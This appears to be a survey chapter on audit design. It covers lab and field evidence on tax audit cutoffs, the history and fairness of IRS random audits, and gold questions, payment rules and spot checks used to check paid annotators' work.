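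Researchers have tested the rebates in the theory of random audits less than the audits themselves. Henderson, in *Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating*, ran an online experiment with rewards for people whom an audit found to be honest. Small chances of large rewards reduced cheating when combined with punishments, but small rewards had no effect on cheating or increased it.

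In most of these experiments, audits also detect all evasion, but Kasper and Alm cite early research suggesting that even senior US tax examiners detect only about half of it. A cutoff that deters students in the lab may therefore deter real taxpayers less.

The choice of participants may matter more than the design. Choo, Fonseca and Myles (2014) ran the same kind of experiment with 200 students, 200 employees whose tax is paid through a third party, and 120 self-employed people who file their own returns. The students complied least and reacted most to changes in the fine and to uncertainty about the audit probability. Both groups of taxpayers complied more and mostly did not react to either. Student experiments may therefore exaggerate how much an agency could gain by changing its audit rule, because many taxpayers would be honest under either rule.

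## Field evidence from tax audits and disclosed cutoffs

Tax agencies routinely use cutoffs but usually keep them secret. According to Andreoni and colleagues, the IRS based slightly over half of its audit selections at least partly on a secret score. *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio and Paradisi, 2022) cites a 2017 survey in which half of 58 national tax authorities said they used risk profiles to automate case selection. Agencies in Australia, Germany, New Zealand and the United States have audited businesses whose accounting ratios fell outside the cutoffs for their sector.

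A secret cutoff works differently from the cutoff rule in the theory. The office can still audit the most suspicious returns, but a taxpayer who doesn't know the cutoff can't tell whether a given report is safe, so audits look random to him. A published cutoff keeps people below it honest because they know they will be audited, and a secret cutoff removes that certainty.

A few governments have told taxpayers what to aim for. Australia publishes benchmarks for each industry, and Greece has published target profit margins. The most detailed evidence comes from Italy.

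### Italy's disclosed cutoffs

In 1998, Italy introduced the Sector Studies, an audit system for self-employed people and firms with revenues of up to €5.2 million. The tax agency used past returns to estimate how much revenue a business should have, given its sector, costs, staff, equipment and premises. Before each filing season, it released free software called Gerico, which showed owners this "presumed revenue" when they entered their data. If an owner declared at least that much, the law exempted him from audits under the Sector Studies, though the agency could still audit him for other reasons.

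Each business therefore had its own cutoff, which the owner learned months after the tax year had ended. By then he could still change his report, but not how much business he had done.

Official figures for 2007 to 2010 imply that crossing the cutoff reduced the risk of an audit by only about a third, from 10.5% below it to 7.1% above. Di Gregorio and Paradisi estimate that owners behaved as if the risks were 15.6% and 10.8%. By the definitions used here, the audit policy was a report-contingent random rule with a single step.

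Even the higher audit rates are far too low to stop cheating in the basic model. The minimum fine equalled the evaded tax, so deterrence would take an audit probability of 50%. Di Gregorio and Paradisi therefore assume that effort and possible guilt also discourage taxpayers from hiding revenue, and that each further euro is harder to hide.

Suppose hiding an amount *e* costs the owner *e*²/200 and the tax rate is 25%. The table compares a secret flat audit rate of 12.5% with a disclosed cutoff at 100, where the audit rate is 15% below the cutoff and 10% at or above it.

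| True revenue | Report under the secret flat rate | Report under the disclosed cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 71.25 | 72.50 |
| 112 | 93.25 | 100.00 |
| 119 | 100.25 | 100.00 |
| 150 | 131.25 | 130.00 |

The owner with 112 raises his report most, because reaching the cutoff lowers his audit risk. The owner with 150 hides more than before, because he now knows he is relatively safe. Whether disclosure raises revenue overall depends on how many owners are in each position.

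Italian owners clearly noticed the cutoff. In 2007 to 2010, the excess of returns within one percentage point above it was 9.6 times the number expected from a smooth distribution. The clustering was strongest where evasion seems easiest, such as among the self-employed and in trades that sell to final consumers. Owners also didn't get better at hitting a new cutoff over the years after its introduction, though they might have if they had been adjusting their actual business.

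Di Gregorio and Paradisi had no data on the same businesses under a secret rule, so they used a model to estimate what owners would have reported. They divided the owners who pay personal income tax into 300 groups by region, sector and size. Disclosure raised average declared revenue by 7.7% compared with a case in which everyone perceived the lower audit risk, and by 6.3% compared with one in which everyone perceived the higher risk. The second comparison favors secrecy, because auditing everyone at the higher rate would take more audits. Some owners hid more revenue because they felt safer, but this offset less than a fifth of the gain.

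They also calculate that each euro spent on the system brought in about €64 in tax. The figure includes the cost of the statistical work but not that of the audits.

A reform that began in 2011 provides more direct evidence. If owners met their cutoff and their accounts passed some further checks, the government protected them from other kinds of audit and gave the agency less time to reopen their returns. It promised closer scrutiny of everyone else. The government introduced the scheme sector by sector, so Di Gregorio and Paradisi could compare sectors that had joined with those that had not yet done so.

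Owners' reports moved closer to the cutoff, whether they had been above or below it. Overall, average declared revenue was 2.4% higher in the first year and 20.4% higher by the sixth. Gross profits, which are closer to what the government taxes, were 16.2% higher on average. Owners also declared higher costs, which offset part of the extra revenue. They could offset only so much this way, because higher declared costs also raise the revenue that the software predicts.

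In a later version of the paper, Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori (2024) use the reform to argue that the disclosed cutoff had already been better than a secret flat rule with more audits. They show that, under certain conditions, each widening of the gap in audit risk raises less revenue than the one before, so if widening an existing gap still raised revenue, opening it must have raised revenue too.

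The conditions are that the agency carries out few audits, that the reform didn't raise the audit risk below the cutoff too much relative to how much it lowered the risk above, and that enough businesses have true revenues in the range where businesses start reporting revenue at the cutoff. If true revenues follow a bell curve centred on the cutoff, the last condition holds as long as businesses hide less than one standard deviation of revenue. Di Gregorio and colleagues consider this a very weak requirement.

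The same reasoning makes their two sets of estimates hard to reconcile. The reform raised declared revenue by about 12% on average, more than the 6.3% to 7.7% attributed to the original cutoff. If each widening of the gap in perceived audit risk raises declared revenue by less than the one before, the reform must have more than doubled that gap, from 4.8 percentage points to at least 12. That is possible, and the samples also differ, since the reform study covers only businesses that filed every year, which tend to be larger and more compliant. But one of the estimates may be too high or too low.

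The study also compares disclosure with a secret flat lottery, which few agencies use. Disclosure would have a harder time outperforming a secret rule that targeted businesses declaring much less than the software expected. Even so, the study is the closest field research has come to comparing a cutoff with a lottery at equal cost, which few other studies attempt.

### Income that someone else reports

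An employer's wage report gives each employee a personal cutoff. The Danish experiment shows how well these cutoffs work. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2009) studied about 42,800 filers. The tax authority audited a randomly chosen half of them, who got no warning and did not know about the study.

The auditors found evasion worth only 1.8% of total reported income. People had evaded tax on about 37% of the income that only they reported, but on 0.3% of the income that employers, banks and others reported for them, which made up about 95% of the total. Age, sex and place of residence mattered little compared with whether someone had income that nobody else reported. Kleven and colleagues conclude that most Danes are unable to cheat rather than unwilling.

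Their model also explains why a low audit rate can be enough. Suppose the probability of detection *p* rises with the amount hidden, and *ε* is the percentage by which it rises when that amount grows by 1%. With a penalty of *f* times the evaded tax, hiding more stops being profitable when

*p* × (1 + *f*) × (1 + *ε*) = 1.

If the fine equals the evaded tax and *ε* is 1.5, a detection probability of 20% is enough, rather than 50%, because each extra krone a taxpayer hides also raises the chance that what he has already hidden will be detected.

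The following year, people from the audited half reported 1.1% more net income than the others, and almost all of the difference was in self-reported income. The extra tax they paid was more than half of what the audits had recovered.

The authority then sent letters to randomly chosen employees from both halves. Some letters said the recipient would certainly be audited, and others said that half of the people in the recipient's group would be. Danish filers receive a return prefilled with figures from employers and banks, and those who got a letter were more likely to correct it upwards. They also made slightly more downward corrections, but that effect was statistically insignificant for almost every kind of income. The audit probability stated in each letter did not depend on what the person reported, so the experiment tests flat rules at two rates and provides little evidence about cutoffs.

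### Random and risk-based selection

Most field studies measure how people behave after an audit, not how an audit rule affects people who are never audited. In laboratory experiments, people often complied less after an audit, but in most field studies they complied more.

Such effects are hard to measure when the agency audits the returns it finds suspicious. Norwegian taxpayers who claimed unusually large deductions in 2013 but were not selected for a random audit cut their claims from about 49,000 kroner to 36,000 the next year and 30,000 the year after. A large claim is often a one-off, so if the agency had audited these people, the same drop would have looked like an effect of the audits in a simple before-and-after comparison.

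Løyland, Raaum and colleagues (2019), in *Compliance effects of risk-based tax audits*, avoided this problem by using random selection. From about 310,000 people with large self-reported deductions, the Norwegian tax agency randomly chose 15,000 and audited them by post. About 20% had claimed something they weren't entitled to. Over the next four years combined, the audited people claimed an average of 6,707 kroner less than the others, which was more than the audits themselves had corrected. The difference was slightly larger when Løyland and colleagues included spouses' claims, so spouses hadn't taken over the deductions.

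The agency used the results to train a machine learning model that gives each taxpayer a risk score. For the 2014 tax year, it audited all 6,500 people with scores above a cutoff. Taxpayers could not deliberately stay below the cutoff, because it was secret and the score combined nearly 50 characteristics. People just above and just below it were therefore alike except for the audit, so comparing them estimates the audit's effect almost as reliably as random selection would.

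People just above the cutoff claimed about 21,000 kroner less over the next three years. In the random audits, people in the highest quarter of the risk scale claimed about 18,000 less over four years, while those in the lowest quarter hardly changed what they claimed. So people with similar scores responded about equally to random and risk-based selection, and the two methods differ mostly in whom they select.

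At Norway's tax rate of 23% on this kind of income, the later fall in deductions raised about 1,500 kroner in tax per random audit and 4,800 per audit at the cutoff. An audit cost about 1,330 kroner, so even the random audits paid for themselves through later tax alone. Løyland and colleagues calculate that auditing anyone with a risk score above 0.2 raises more than it costs. The agency's cutoff was above 0.75, so it would have audited far more people if it had aimed only to maximize net revenue.

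These later gains depend on the audit finding something. The Norwegian agency usually didn't contact people whose deductions it accepted, so most of them never knew they had been audited. *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers*, a study of ordinary Italian audits, also finds that reported income rises after an audit, but not if the auditors assess no extra income. If a cutoff rule works as in the theory, no audit leads to extra income being assessed. An agency that judged the rule by how audited people changed, or by the tax recovered, would then see no benefit.

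### Returns per dollar in the United States

*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an extra dollar spent on auditing Americans in the top tenth of incomes brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for those in the bottom half.

In the 2023 version, Boning and colleagues explain that they reached these figures by studying in-person audits of returns for 2010 to 2014, using the IRS's own records of staff time and overheads. Auditors' wages for the hours they spent on audits made up a fifth of the full cost. Auditing a taxpayer in the bottom half of incomes cost $5,218 on average, and the immediate return was $0.96 per dollar spent. Auditing one in the top 0.1% cost $15,170 on average, but the immediate return was $6.29 per dollar.

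An agency deciding whether to expand needs to know how much revenue additional audits would raise. Audit rates fell by 40% over the period while revenue per audit hour stayed about the same, which suggests that the IRS did not cut its least productive audits first. Because some overheads wouldn't grow with more audits, Boning and colleagues estimated an immediate return of $1.31 on an additional dollar spent in the bottom half.

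To measure later deterrence, they used the IRS's random audits and followed people for up to 14 years. The extra tax people paid in later years was worth 3.2 times what the original audit raised. Adding this to the $1.31 gives an estimated return of about $5.50, roughly three quarters of which comes from later behaviour.

That multiple is the most uncertain part of the calculation. Boning and colleagues measured it on randomly selected people and applied it to ordinary audits, which the IRS targets. The Norwegian results give some support for doing so, because the later effect there was also roughly proportional to the amount corrected. But Løyland and colleagues point out that agencies often tell people when a research audit is random, which may change what those people learn from it. The multiple was similar across income groups, although there were too few random audits in the top 1% for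 a precise estimate.

The high returns from auditing people at the top don't contradict the cutoff models, in which the office audits low reports to deter people with higher incomes, not to recover money. Boning and colleagues measure only what audited people pay, so their figures can't show which reports to audit within one audit class. The figures are more useful for deciding how to divide a budget between classes.

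The form of the audit can matter as much as the method of selection. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) compared about 17,000 self-employed Americans whose 2014 returns the IRS had audited with similar people it had not audited. Because the IRS had chosen these returns for their risk, the comparison depends on statistical matching and is less reliable than one based on random selection.

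Face-to-face audits that began before taxpayers filed their next return raised reported tax by an average of 42% over the following two years. Postal audits that began before the next return was filed lowered reported tax by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second, but those that began afterward raised it by 26%.

Beer and colleagues could not explain the difference by the issues the audits covered, and they suspect a psychological cause. Many people may not recognize a letter as an audit. In a survey of people the IRS had audited by mail, most said they had not been audited. By 2023, the IRS did about 85% of its audits of individuals by mail, at an average cost of $564, compared with $6,418 for an in-person audit.

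## The burden and legitimacy of random audits at the US tax agency

Much of the evidence on how audits change later reporting comes from people whom tax agencies audited at random. Nobody suspected these people of anything, and in the United States their treatment became a political issue. The IRS gave up the first of its two random audit programs in 1995 under pressure from Congress. The second burdens taxpayers less but produces results slowly.

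### Every line of the return

The Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program began in 1962. The GAO told a House subcommittee in July 1995 that IRS auditors examined every line of each return in a random sample. The IRS generally did this for individuals every three years, and a round took more than four and a half years from planning to final analysis.

The IRS had doubts about the program before Congress did. By September 1992, its officials wanted to halve the sample of individual returns to about 25,000 and stop checking every line. The GAO objected in *Tax Administration* (1993) that unchecked lines would leave gaps in the data. The IRS then planned a larger round instead.

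The new round was to cover about 153,000 returns for 1994, about 93,000 of them from individuals and the rest from small corporations and partnerships. The press called these the "audits from hell". According to The Spokesman-Review's *Irs Puts Off ‘Audits From Hell’ Until Dec. 1*, taxpayers would have to prove everything on their returns, and couples filing jointly would have to produce a marriage license.

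Witnesses at the July hearing complained that a few people would bear the burden of research that benefited everyone. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *2026 Purple Book* (2025), a list of reforms proposed by the head of the Taxpayer Advocate Service, reports that the House Budget Committee then proposed a tax credit of up to $3,000 for the expenses of those selected, but Congress did not adopt it. On October 23, the IRS postponed the round indefinitely, and it never took place. A 1996 GAO report, also called *Tax Administration*, attributed the decision to budget worries but also described heavy pressure from Congress, taxpayer groups and paid tax preparers.

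The New York Times had put the cost of the round at $2 billion, which was too high. The IRS expected to spend $559 million on the audits and to lose $1.5 billion that it could have raised from ordinary audits. But it would have paid the auditors either way, so adding the two figures counts their time twice. The random audits would also have brought in about $685 million. The government would therefore have lost about $815 million, or roughly $5,300 for each return in the sample.

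### Why the IRS wants random audits

The IRS uses the results of random audits to update its scoring formula. In 1968, the year before it started using the formula, 43% of its audits of individuals led to no change in their tax. By 1994, the share was below 15%.

At the 1990 audit rate of 0.8%, the IRS audited at least 800,000 individuals a year, so a fall of 28 percentage points in the share of no-change audits would spare about 224,000 honest people a year. The random audits covered 50,000 people every three years, 60% of whom had not underpaid, so they burdened about 10,000 honest people a year. Even if the random data account for only a tenth of the improvement, they spared more than twice as many people as they burdened. This comparison is rough and slightly favors the program, because a line-by-line audit takes longer than an ordinary one.

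The formula becomes less accurate as tax law and people's behaviour change. After the 1995 postponement, the IRS kept scoring individuals with a formula based on 1988 returns. The National Taxpayer Advocate thinks this probably led to more audits of honest people and less revenue.

Random audits can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for. Sparrow (1995), a Harvard lecturer in public policy, told the July hearing that agencies learn most about the problems they already work on, and so keep working on them. He compared this to fishing in the same place every year because you caught fish there before. He accepted that auditors would raise more money by concentrating on known problems, but thought this missed the purpose of the random audits.

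Random audits of returns for 1979 and 1982 showed that many taxpayers were claiming too many dependents. Congress then required people to give a Social Security number for most dependents, and taxpayers claimed seven million fewer dependents the following year.

### A lighter program

The IRS resumed random audits in the early 2000s as the National Research Program, starting with about 45,000 individual returns for 2001. This time, staff first compared each return with information the IRS already had from employers, banks and other sources. They accepted some returns without contacting the taxpayer, settled others by letter, and limited most face-to-face audits to items they could not verify. Only a small group went through the old line-by-line audit, which the IRS used to see what the lighter method missed.

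Starting with the 2006 tax year, the IRS selected about 13,000 individual returns a year and combined the results of several years, an option the GAO had listed in 1996. The New York Times later reported samples of about 5,000 returns for 2017 and 8,000 for 2019.

Smaller samples lose surprisingly little precision. The GAO estimated that the IRS could have cut its 1994 sample by up to 119,000 returns and still produced national figures. Cutting a simple random sample from 153,000 returns to 34,000 only about doubles the margin of error, though it rules out reliable estimates for small areas.

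One of the GAO's suggestions for reducing the number of audits was to leave out returns that looked honest to auditors. This would have done more harm, because a sample without those returns can't reveal kinds of cheating that auditors don't recognize.

The program's results now arrive very late. The IRS put the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time, at $696 billion for 2022. Johnson explains in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that this projection relied on audits of individual returns for 2014 to 2016. The IRS has delayed the update it planned for autumn 2025, and its chief executive has questioned how useful the estimates are.

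New tax breaks can expire before anyone knows how well people comply with their rules. By mid-April 2026, 25 million filers had claimed a new deduction for overtime pay. In *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026*, Holtzblatt (2026) suspects widespread errors because so many people claimed it. She expects no reliable data on compliance before the deduction ends in 2028.

The program still existed at the end of 2025, when the National Taxpayer Advocate said it affects "thousands" of taxpayers. The IRS may have trouble finding auditors for it. The 1995 plan relied on revenue agents for most of the individual audits, and a quarter of the agency's revenue agents left between January and May 2025. Those who remain are harder to spare from audits that raise more money.

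### Equal odds and unequal burdens

Supporters can defend a lottery as fair because everyone runs the same small risk. Sparrow calculated that an individual's chance of selection under the 1995 plan was less than 1 in 3,000 a year. Someone who filed for 45 years would have had a lifetime risk of about 1.4%. With a sample of 8,000, the lifetime risk is closer to 0.2%.

In practice, the odds of selection were unequal, because the IRS divided the 1994 returns into 28 groups and sampled some more heavily than others to get enough cases in each. Businesses that filed their own returns were more than twice as likely to be in the sample as individuals. Statisticians can correct the estimates for this, but the owner of a small corporation would still have faced a higher risk of audit.

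Random audits burden people unequally even when everyone has the same chance of being selected. Suppose a million taxpayers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of an audit that costs $5,000 in fees and lost time. Each taxpayer's expected cost before the draw is 50 cents, but afterward 100 people have each lost $5,000 and the rest have lost nothing.

The same audit is also harder on some people than others. A wealthy taxpayer can hand it to an accountant, while someone with a low income may have to gather the papers alone and miss work. Clinics that receive IRS funding and offer free or very cheap help represented about 21,000 low-income taxpayers in disputes of all kinds in 2024.

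People may also doubt that the draw was random. In 2022, The New York Times reported that the program had selected James Comey, the former FBI director, and his former deputy, Andrew McCabe, both of whom President Trump had publicly attacked. A simple calculation puts the chance of selecting two particular people in those years at about 1 in 590 million, but this exaggerates the coincidence because Trump had many critics and the program samples people with high incomes more heavily.

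The Treasury's inspector general investigated and found no misconduct. Comey received a refund after his audit, according to media reports cited by the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes. But taxpayers could not check the selection themselves, as they could have with a public draw.

### Whom targeted audits select

A lottery may still be fairer than the alternative. Hadi Elzayn, Evelyn Smith and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does not ask about race or use it to select returns. The estimate is a range because the researchers had to infer race from people's names and where they lived.

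The racial gap in audit rates arose mainly among claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-income workers. The IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants. Slemrod notes a related complaint that the IRS spends money policing this credit instead of the kinds of evasion more common among the rich.

Records of ordinary audits were enough to reveal the racial gap, but judging whether the IRS had good reason for it took random audits, which also uncover errors in returns that the IRS would normally have left alone. Elzayn and colleagues used random audits to simulate other ways of choosing which claimants to audit. Choosing those who had underreported the most tax would not have led to a higher audit rate for Black claimants. Trying to avoid no-change audits tended to raise their rate, as did looking for wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax.

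Avoiding no-change audits and uncovering the most money can lead to very different choices. Suppose one return has a 90% chance of a $1,000 error and another has a 50% chance of a $6,000 error. An agency that wants few no-change audits will choose the first, although auditing the second would uncover $3,000 on average instead of $900.

The falling no-change rate is therefore weaker evidence for the selection formula than it seemed. An agency can keep the rate low by auditing people whose small mistakes are easy to prove. Random audit data alone don't prevent this. In 1993, the GAO used random audits to show that a third of the credit's recipients were not entitled to it, which could just as easily have been a reason to audit recipients more.

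In May 2023, the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial research supported the finding of a racial gap. That September, he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce its audits by mail of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit and some similar credits. He also promised to change how the agency selected returns.

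If the agency had chosen all its audits by a lottery with equal odds, it would have audited Black taxpayers at the same rate as everyone else, but the 1988 audits suggest it would have recovered far less money. Using a small lottery alongside targeted audits can keep most of the revenue from targeting and still show whether the targeting is justified.

### Paying the people selected

Compensation can reduce the inequality that a lottery creates. In the example with a million taxpayers, a charge of 50 cents each would cover the losses of all 100 people selected. The law professor Sarah Lawsky discussed such compensation in *Fairly Random: On Compensating Audited Taxpayers* (2008). The following year, the Yale economists Ian Ayres and Barry Nalebuff proposed paying people whom the IRS audits, especially those it selects at random for research.

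The National Taxpayer Advocate proposed compensating audited people only when the audit leads to no change in their tax. Peter Pappas, a critic quoted in bedbuffalos' blog post *Compensating audited taxpayers* (2009), objected that the IRS could recover the money by disallowing more deductions. This is a serious problem for the proposal. If the payment were $3,000 and came from the IRS's budget, an auditor who found a $50 error would save the agency $3,000.

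Paying everyone in the sample from a separate fund would remove that motive. It would give up the rewards for proven honesty that the theory of random audits recommends, but those rewards would be so rare that they would hardly affect anyone's decision to cheat. Paying $3,000 to each of 8,000 people would cost $24 million, about 0.2% of the IRS's regular funding for 2026.

A bill introduced in 2025 would let some individuals deduct up to $5,000 of the expenses they incur in a random audit. The full deduction would save $1,100 for someone who pays tax at 22% and nothing for someone who owes no income tax, so the bill would give the least help to the people likely to bear the heaviest burden.

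The National Taxpayer Advocate also suggests that the IRS consider waiving any tax, interest and penalties that result from a random audit, except in cases of fraud. People might then be more open with auditors, and the estimates would depend less on corrections for undetected cheating. But deliberate cheats would still have reason to hide their cheating. The waiver would also be unequal, since someone selected by the formula would have to pay for a mistake that someone selected at random would not.

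### Keeping the program going

The 1995 round was politically weak because it would have burdened 153,000 people who knew they had been selected. A better formula would have spared many more people an audit, but they would never have known it. Because Congress controlled its budget, the IRS could not guarantee that a program it announced would be carried out.

Small yearly samples are easier to defend, and losing one year of data does less damage than losing a whole round. Paying compensation and drawing the sample in public would give opponents fewer grounds for stopping the program. After the IRS gave up the 1994 round, the next individual returns it audited at random were for 2001, thirteen tax years after the previous set.

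## Hidden test questions and spot checks in paid annotation

Companies that train AI systems pay people to label data, for instance by marking what a picture shows or choosing the better of two chatbot answers. These annotators often earn a few cents per task from companies they never meet, so they can earn more by guessing quickly. The companies can't check every label.

To check annotators' work, companies usually hide gold questions, whose answers they already know, among the ordinary tasks. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, call this the most common form of quality control in paid online work. Under the default settings they describe for Figure Eight, a commercial platform, an annotator first takes a quiz, then works through pages that each contain nine ordinary tasks and one gold question. The platform trusts his work only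 if he has answered at least four gold questions and got 70% of them right. If he falls short, he can lose his place in the job and his pay for it.

### What five gold questions can catch

Suppose a batch of 100 tasks includes five gold questions, every task has two possible answers, and the annotator can't tell which tasks are gold. He guesses on a share *s* of the tasks and gets the rest right. Half of his guesses are right by luck, so he gets any one gold question wrong with probability *s*/2. The chance that he gets at least one of the five wrong is about

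1 − (1 − *s*/2)<sup>5</sup>.

| Share of tasks guessed | Caught if no errors are allowed | Caught if one error is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 2% |
| 20% | 41% | 8% |
| 50% | 76% | 37% |
| 100% | 97% | 81% |

A careful annotator who makes honest mistakes on 5% of tasks is as likely to fail as one who guesses on 10%. A platform that allows no errors would reject 23% of these careful annotators in every batch. Allowing one error reduces this to 2%, but the platform then misses most annotators who guess on half the tasks.

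The pass mark also affects how much an annotator can gain by guessing. Suppose the batch pays $10, he loses all of it if he fails, and answering a task carefully takes effort worth 6 cents to him. If the platform allows no errors, a single guess saves him 6 cents of effort but costs him 25 cents on average, because there is a 2.5% chance that the task is gold and his guess is wrong, so he does better to answer every task carefully. If the platform allows one error, he does best by guessing on about 15 tasks, which saves 90 cents of effort and costs about 48 cents on average.

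A 5% check rate is enough under the strict pass mark because one wrong answer puts the pay for all 100 tasks at risk. That pay is 167 times what a worker saves by guessing once, a far heavier penalty than tax offices can usually impose.

### Writing the questions

A gold question should look like an ordinary task, and it needs an answer that nobody could reasonably dispute. The right answers should vary from question to question, or annotators will learn to expect one of them. For each gold question, the company pays an expert to settle the answer and then pays annotators for labels it already has.

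In 2011, Oleson and colleagues proposed programmatic gold, in which a program makes test questions from tasks whose answers are already known. It alters a correct item to introduce a kind of error that annotators often miss. Suppose annotators check whether a web page belongs to a particular restaurant, and they often accept the page of a restaurant with the same name in another town. The program can take a correct match and change the town, which makes "no" the right answer. It can make many test questions this way from one expert answer.

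Gold questions can also train annotators. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports that "visible gold", or gold questions that the platform doesn't hide from annotators, helped them draw boxes around objects in pictures 7% more accurately.

### Pay that doubles

A pass mark gives an annotator no reason to admit that he doesn't know an answer. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) let annotators skip questions and designed a payment rule that makes skipping worthwhile when they are unsure.

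In their example, a task contains three gold questions and the reward starts at 10 cents. It doubles for every gold question the annotator gets right, stays the same for every one he skips, and falls to zero if he gets any wrong. The most he can earn is 80 cents.

Suppose a worker is 70% sure of an answer. If the question is a hidden test question, answering has a 70% chance of doubling his reward and a 30% chance of reducing it to zero, so on average it multiplies his reward by 1.4. If he is only 40% sure, answering multiplies it by 0.8 on average, and he should skip the question. He should answer whenever he is more than 50% sure. Since he doesn't know which questions are tests, he should apply this rule to all of them.

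A company that wants answers only from people whose confidence exceeds some other threshold *T* can multiply the reward by 1/*T* for each correct answer. If there are only two possible answers, *T* has to be above 50%, because everyone is at least 50% confident in the answer they think is more likely.

Losing everything after one error seems harsh, but Shah and Zhou prove that no other incentive compatible rule meets a mild condition. The condition is that someone who gets every gold question he attempts wrong receives the minimum payment, here zero. The proof starts from an annotator whose confidence is exactly *T*. He must be indifferent between answering and skipping, so

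*T* × (pay if right) + (1 − *T*) × (pay if wrong) = pay if he skips.

Suppose a worker gets one gold question wrong and skips the others, so he is paid nothing. Under the equation, his average pay would still have been zero if he had answered one of the skipped questions. Pay can't be negative, so it must be zero whether that answer was right or wrong. Repeating the argument for the other questions shows that a single error always reduces his pay to zero. The equation then implies that a right answer pays 1/*T* times as much as skipping.

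The table compares this rule with an incentive-compatible rule that adds up separate rewards. There are three gold questions with two options each, the threshold is 75%, and the maximum is 80 cents.

| Annotator's answers to the gold questions | Multiplied rewards | Added rewards |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 80 | 80 |
| Two right, one skipped | 60 | 73 |
| Two right, one wrong | 0 | 53 |
| All skipped | 34 | 60 |
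| All guessed (average) | 10 | 40 |

Someone who skips every question still earns 34 cents. Shah and Zhou prove that a company can't avoid paying for no work when some of the questions are not gold. If it paid nothing to people with no right answers, someone unsure of every answer would have a reason to guess.

Shah and Zhou tested the rule in nine experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where businesses post small paid tasks. The tasks ranged from labelling pictures to transcribing speech. In each experiment, 35 people worked under each of three schemes: a fixed amount per correct answer with no option to skip, the doubling rule, and a version that also asked people how confident they were. Both new schemes led to far fewer errors among the questions people attempted, usually for the same money or less. When Shah and Zhou combined several people's answers by majority vote in the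 five multiple-choice experiments, the doubling rule usually lowered the final error rate, in many cases by half or more.

Part of this gain may have come from the option to skip, which nobody tested with ordinary pay. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary, since people who see a payment rule for a few minutes are unlikely to work out the best response to it.

### Spot checks and payments for agreement

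In a spot check, an expert evaluates a randomly chosen piece of ordinary work. Experts are expensive, so some schemes pay annotators for agreeing with one another. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) asked whether such payments reduce the number of spot checks a company needs, and found that they can increase it.

The main example is a class of students who grade one another's essays. Each student can read an essay carefully or just glance at its length. If everyone grades by length, their grades match and they collect the payments without reading anything. The laboratory taxpayers who agreed in a chat to report almost no income exploited a similar weakness.

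Under the simpler scheme, the teacher marks a share *p* of the essays herself, rewards students for agreeing with her on those, and gives a fixed reward for the rest. Suppose a student considers the effort of careful reading equivalent to losing 2 points, and careful reading earns him 10 more points on average when the teacher checks. Reading carefully is worthwhile if 10*p* is at least 2, so she has to mark at least 20% of the essays.

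Now suppose she replaces the fixed reward with 10 points for agreeing with a classmate. Students who all grade by length always agree, so they earn 10 points per unchecked essay. Students who all read carefully agree 80% of the time and earn 8. For careful reading to leave everyone better off, the checks must make up for this loss as well as the effort:

10*p* ≥ 2 + 2 × (1 − *p*).

The teacher therefore has to mark a third of the essays. Even then, a class that already grades by length may keep doing so. If one student starts reading carefully and agrees with the others only half the time, he earns 5 points per unchecked essay instead of 10, and the teacher would have to mark 47% of the essays to make him switch to reading.

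Gao and colleagues prove that spot checks alone never need a higher check rate than spot checks combined with agreement payments if one condition holds. The condition is that, if reading took no effort and the teacher checked nothing, no student would gain by being the only one to stop grading by the shortcut, and students would still prefer everyone using the shortcut to everyone grading honestly. This condition can fail if careful students agree with each other more often than lazy ones do, because agreement payments then reward care.

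Under natural assumptions, the condition holds for every agreement scheme that Gao and colleagues knew of that doesn't require the company to know in advance how annotators' impressions are distributed. Spot checks alone also give a stronger guarantee, because a student who expects them does best by reading carefully, no matter what his classmates do.

The comparison counts only the checks, not the cost of the rewards, so it suits grades and points better than cash. It also assumes that the teacher checks every essay with the same probability. Gao and colleagues suggest that if the probability depended on the grades, fewer checks might be enough to expose lazy groups. The flat random rule would then become a report-contingent one.

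### When annotators recognize the gold

Companies reuse gold questions to save money, so annotators see them more often than ordinary tasks. Checco and colleagues showed that annotators can use this difference to identify the gold questions if they pool information about what they have seen.

In one model, gold questions make up 5% of the tasks and each annotator does only ten tasks. Once 50 people have taken part, the chance of recognizing a gold question is above 99.9%.

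They then simulated the effect using records from two real jobs. In the first, with 336 annotators, people who answered carefully only when they suspected a gold question could finish in a fifth of the time and still stay above the 70% pass mark. That held when gold questions were scarce or when few people labelled each ordinary task. In the second job, where 4.3% of the questions were gold, annotators could save about half their time while their measured accuracy fell by 4%.

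These figures assume that every annotator takes part. Checco and colleagues estimate that if only a tenth of them did, they would save hardly any time.

Real annotators behaved better than the simulated ones in an experiment with 244 people, some of whom received a tool that marked every gold question. Those with the tool spent more time on the marked questions but didn't neglect the others, and their average accuracy per page was 87.3%, compared with 79.4% for those without it. Checco and colleagues suggest that people may work better when they worry less about hidden tests. But the people running the job supplied the tool, and annotators who sought one out to save time might use it differently.

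A larger pool of gold questions makes each one harder to recognize but is expensive. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of gold from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of a job. Changing the order in which annotators see a fixed pool hardly helped in their simulations, because the same few questions kept recurring. Programmatic gold is also easy to recognize if the generated questions are too similar.

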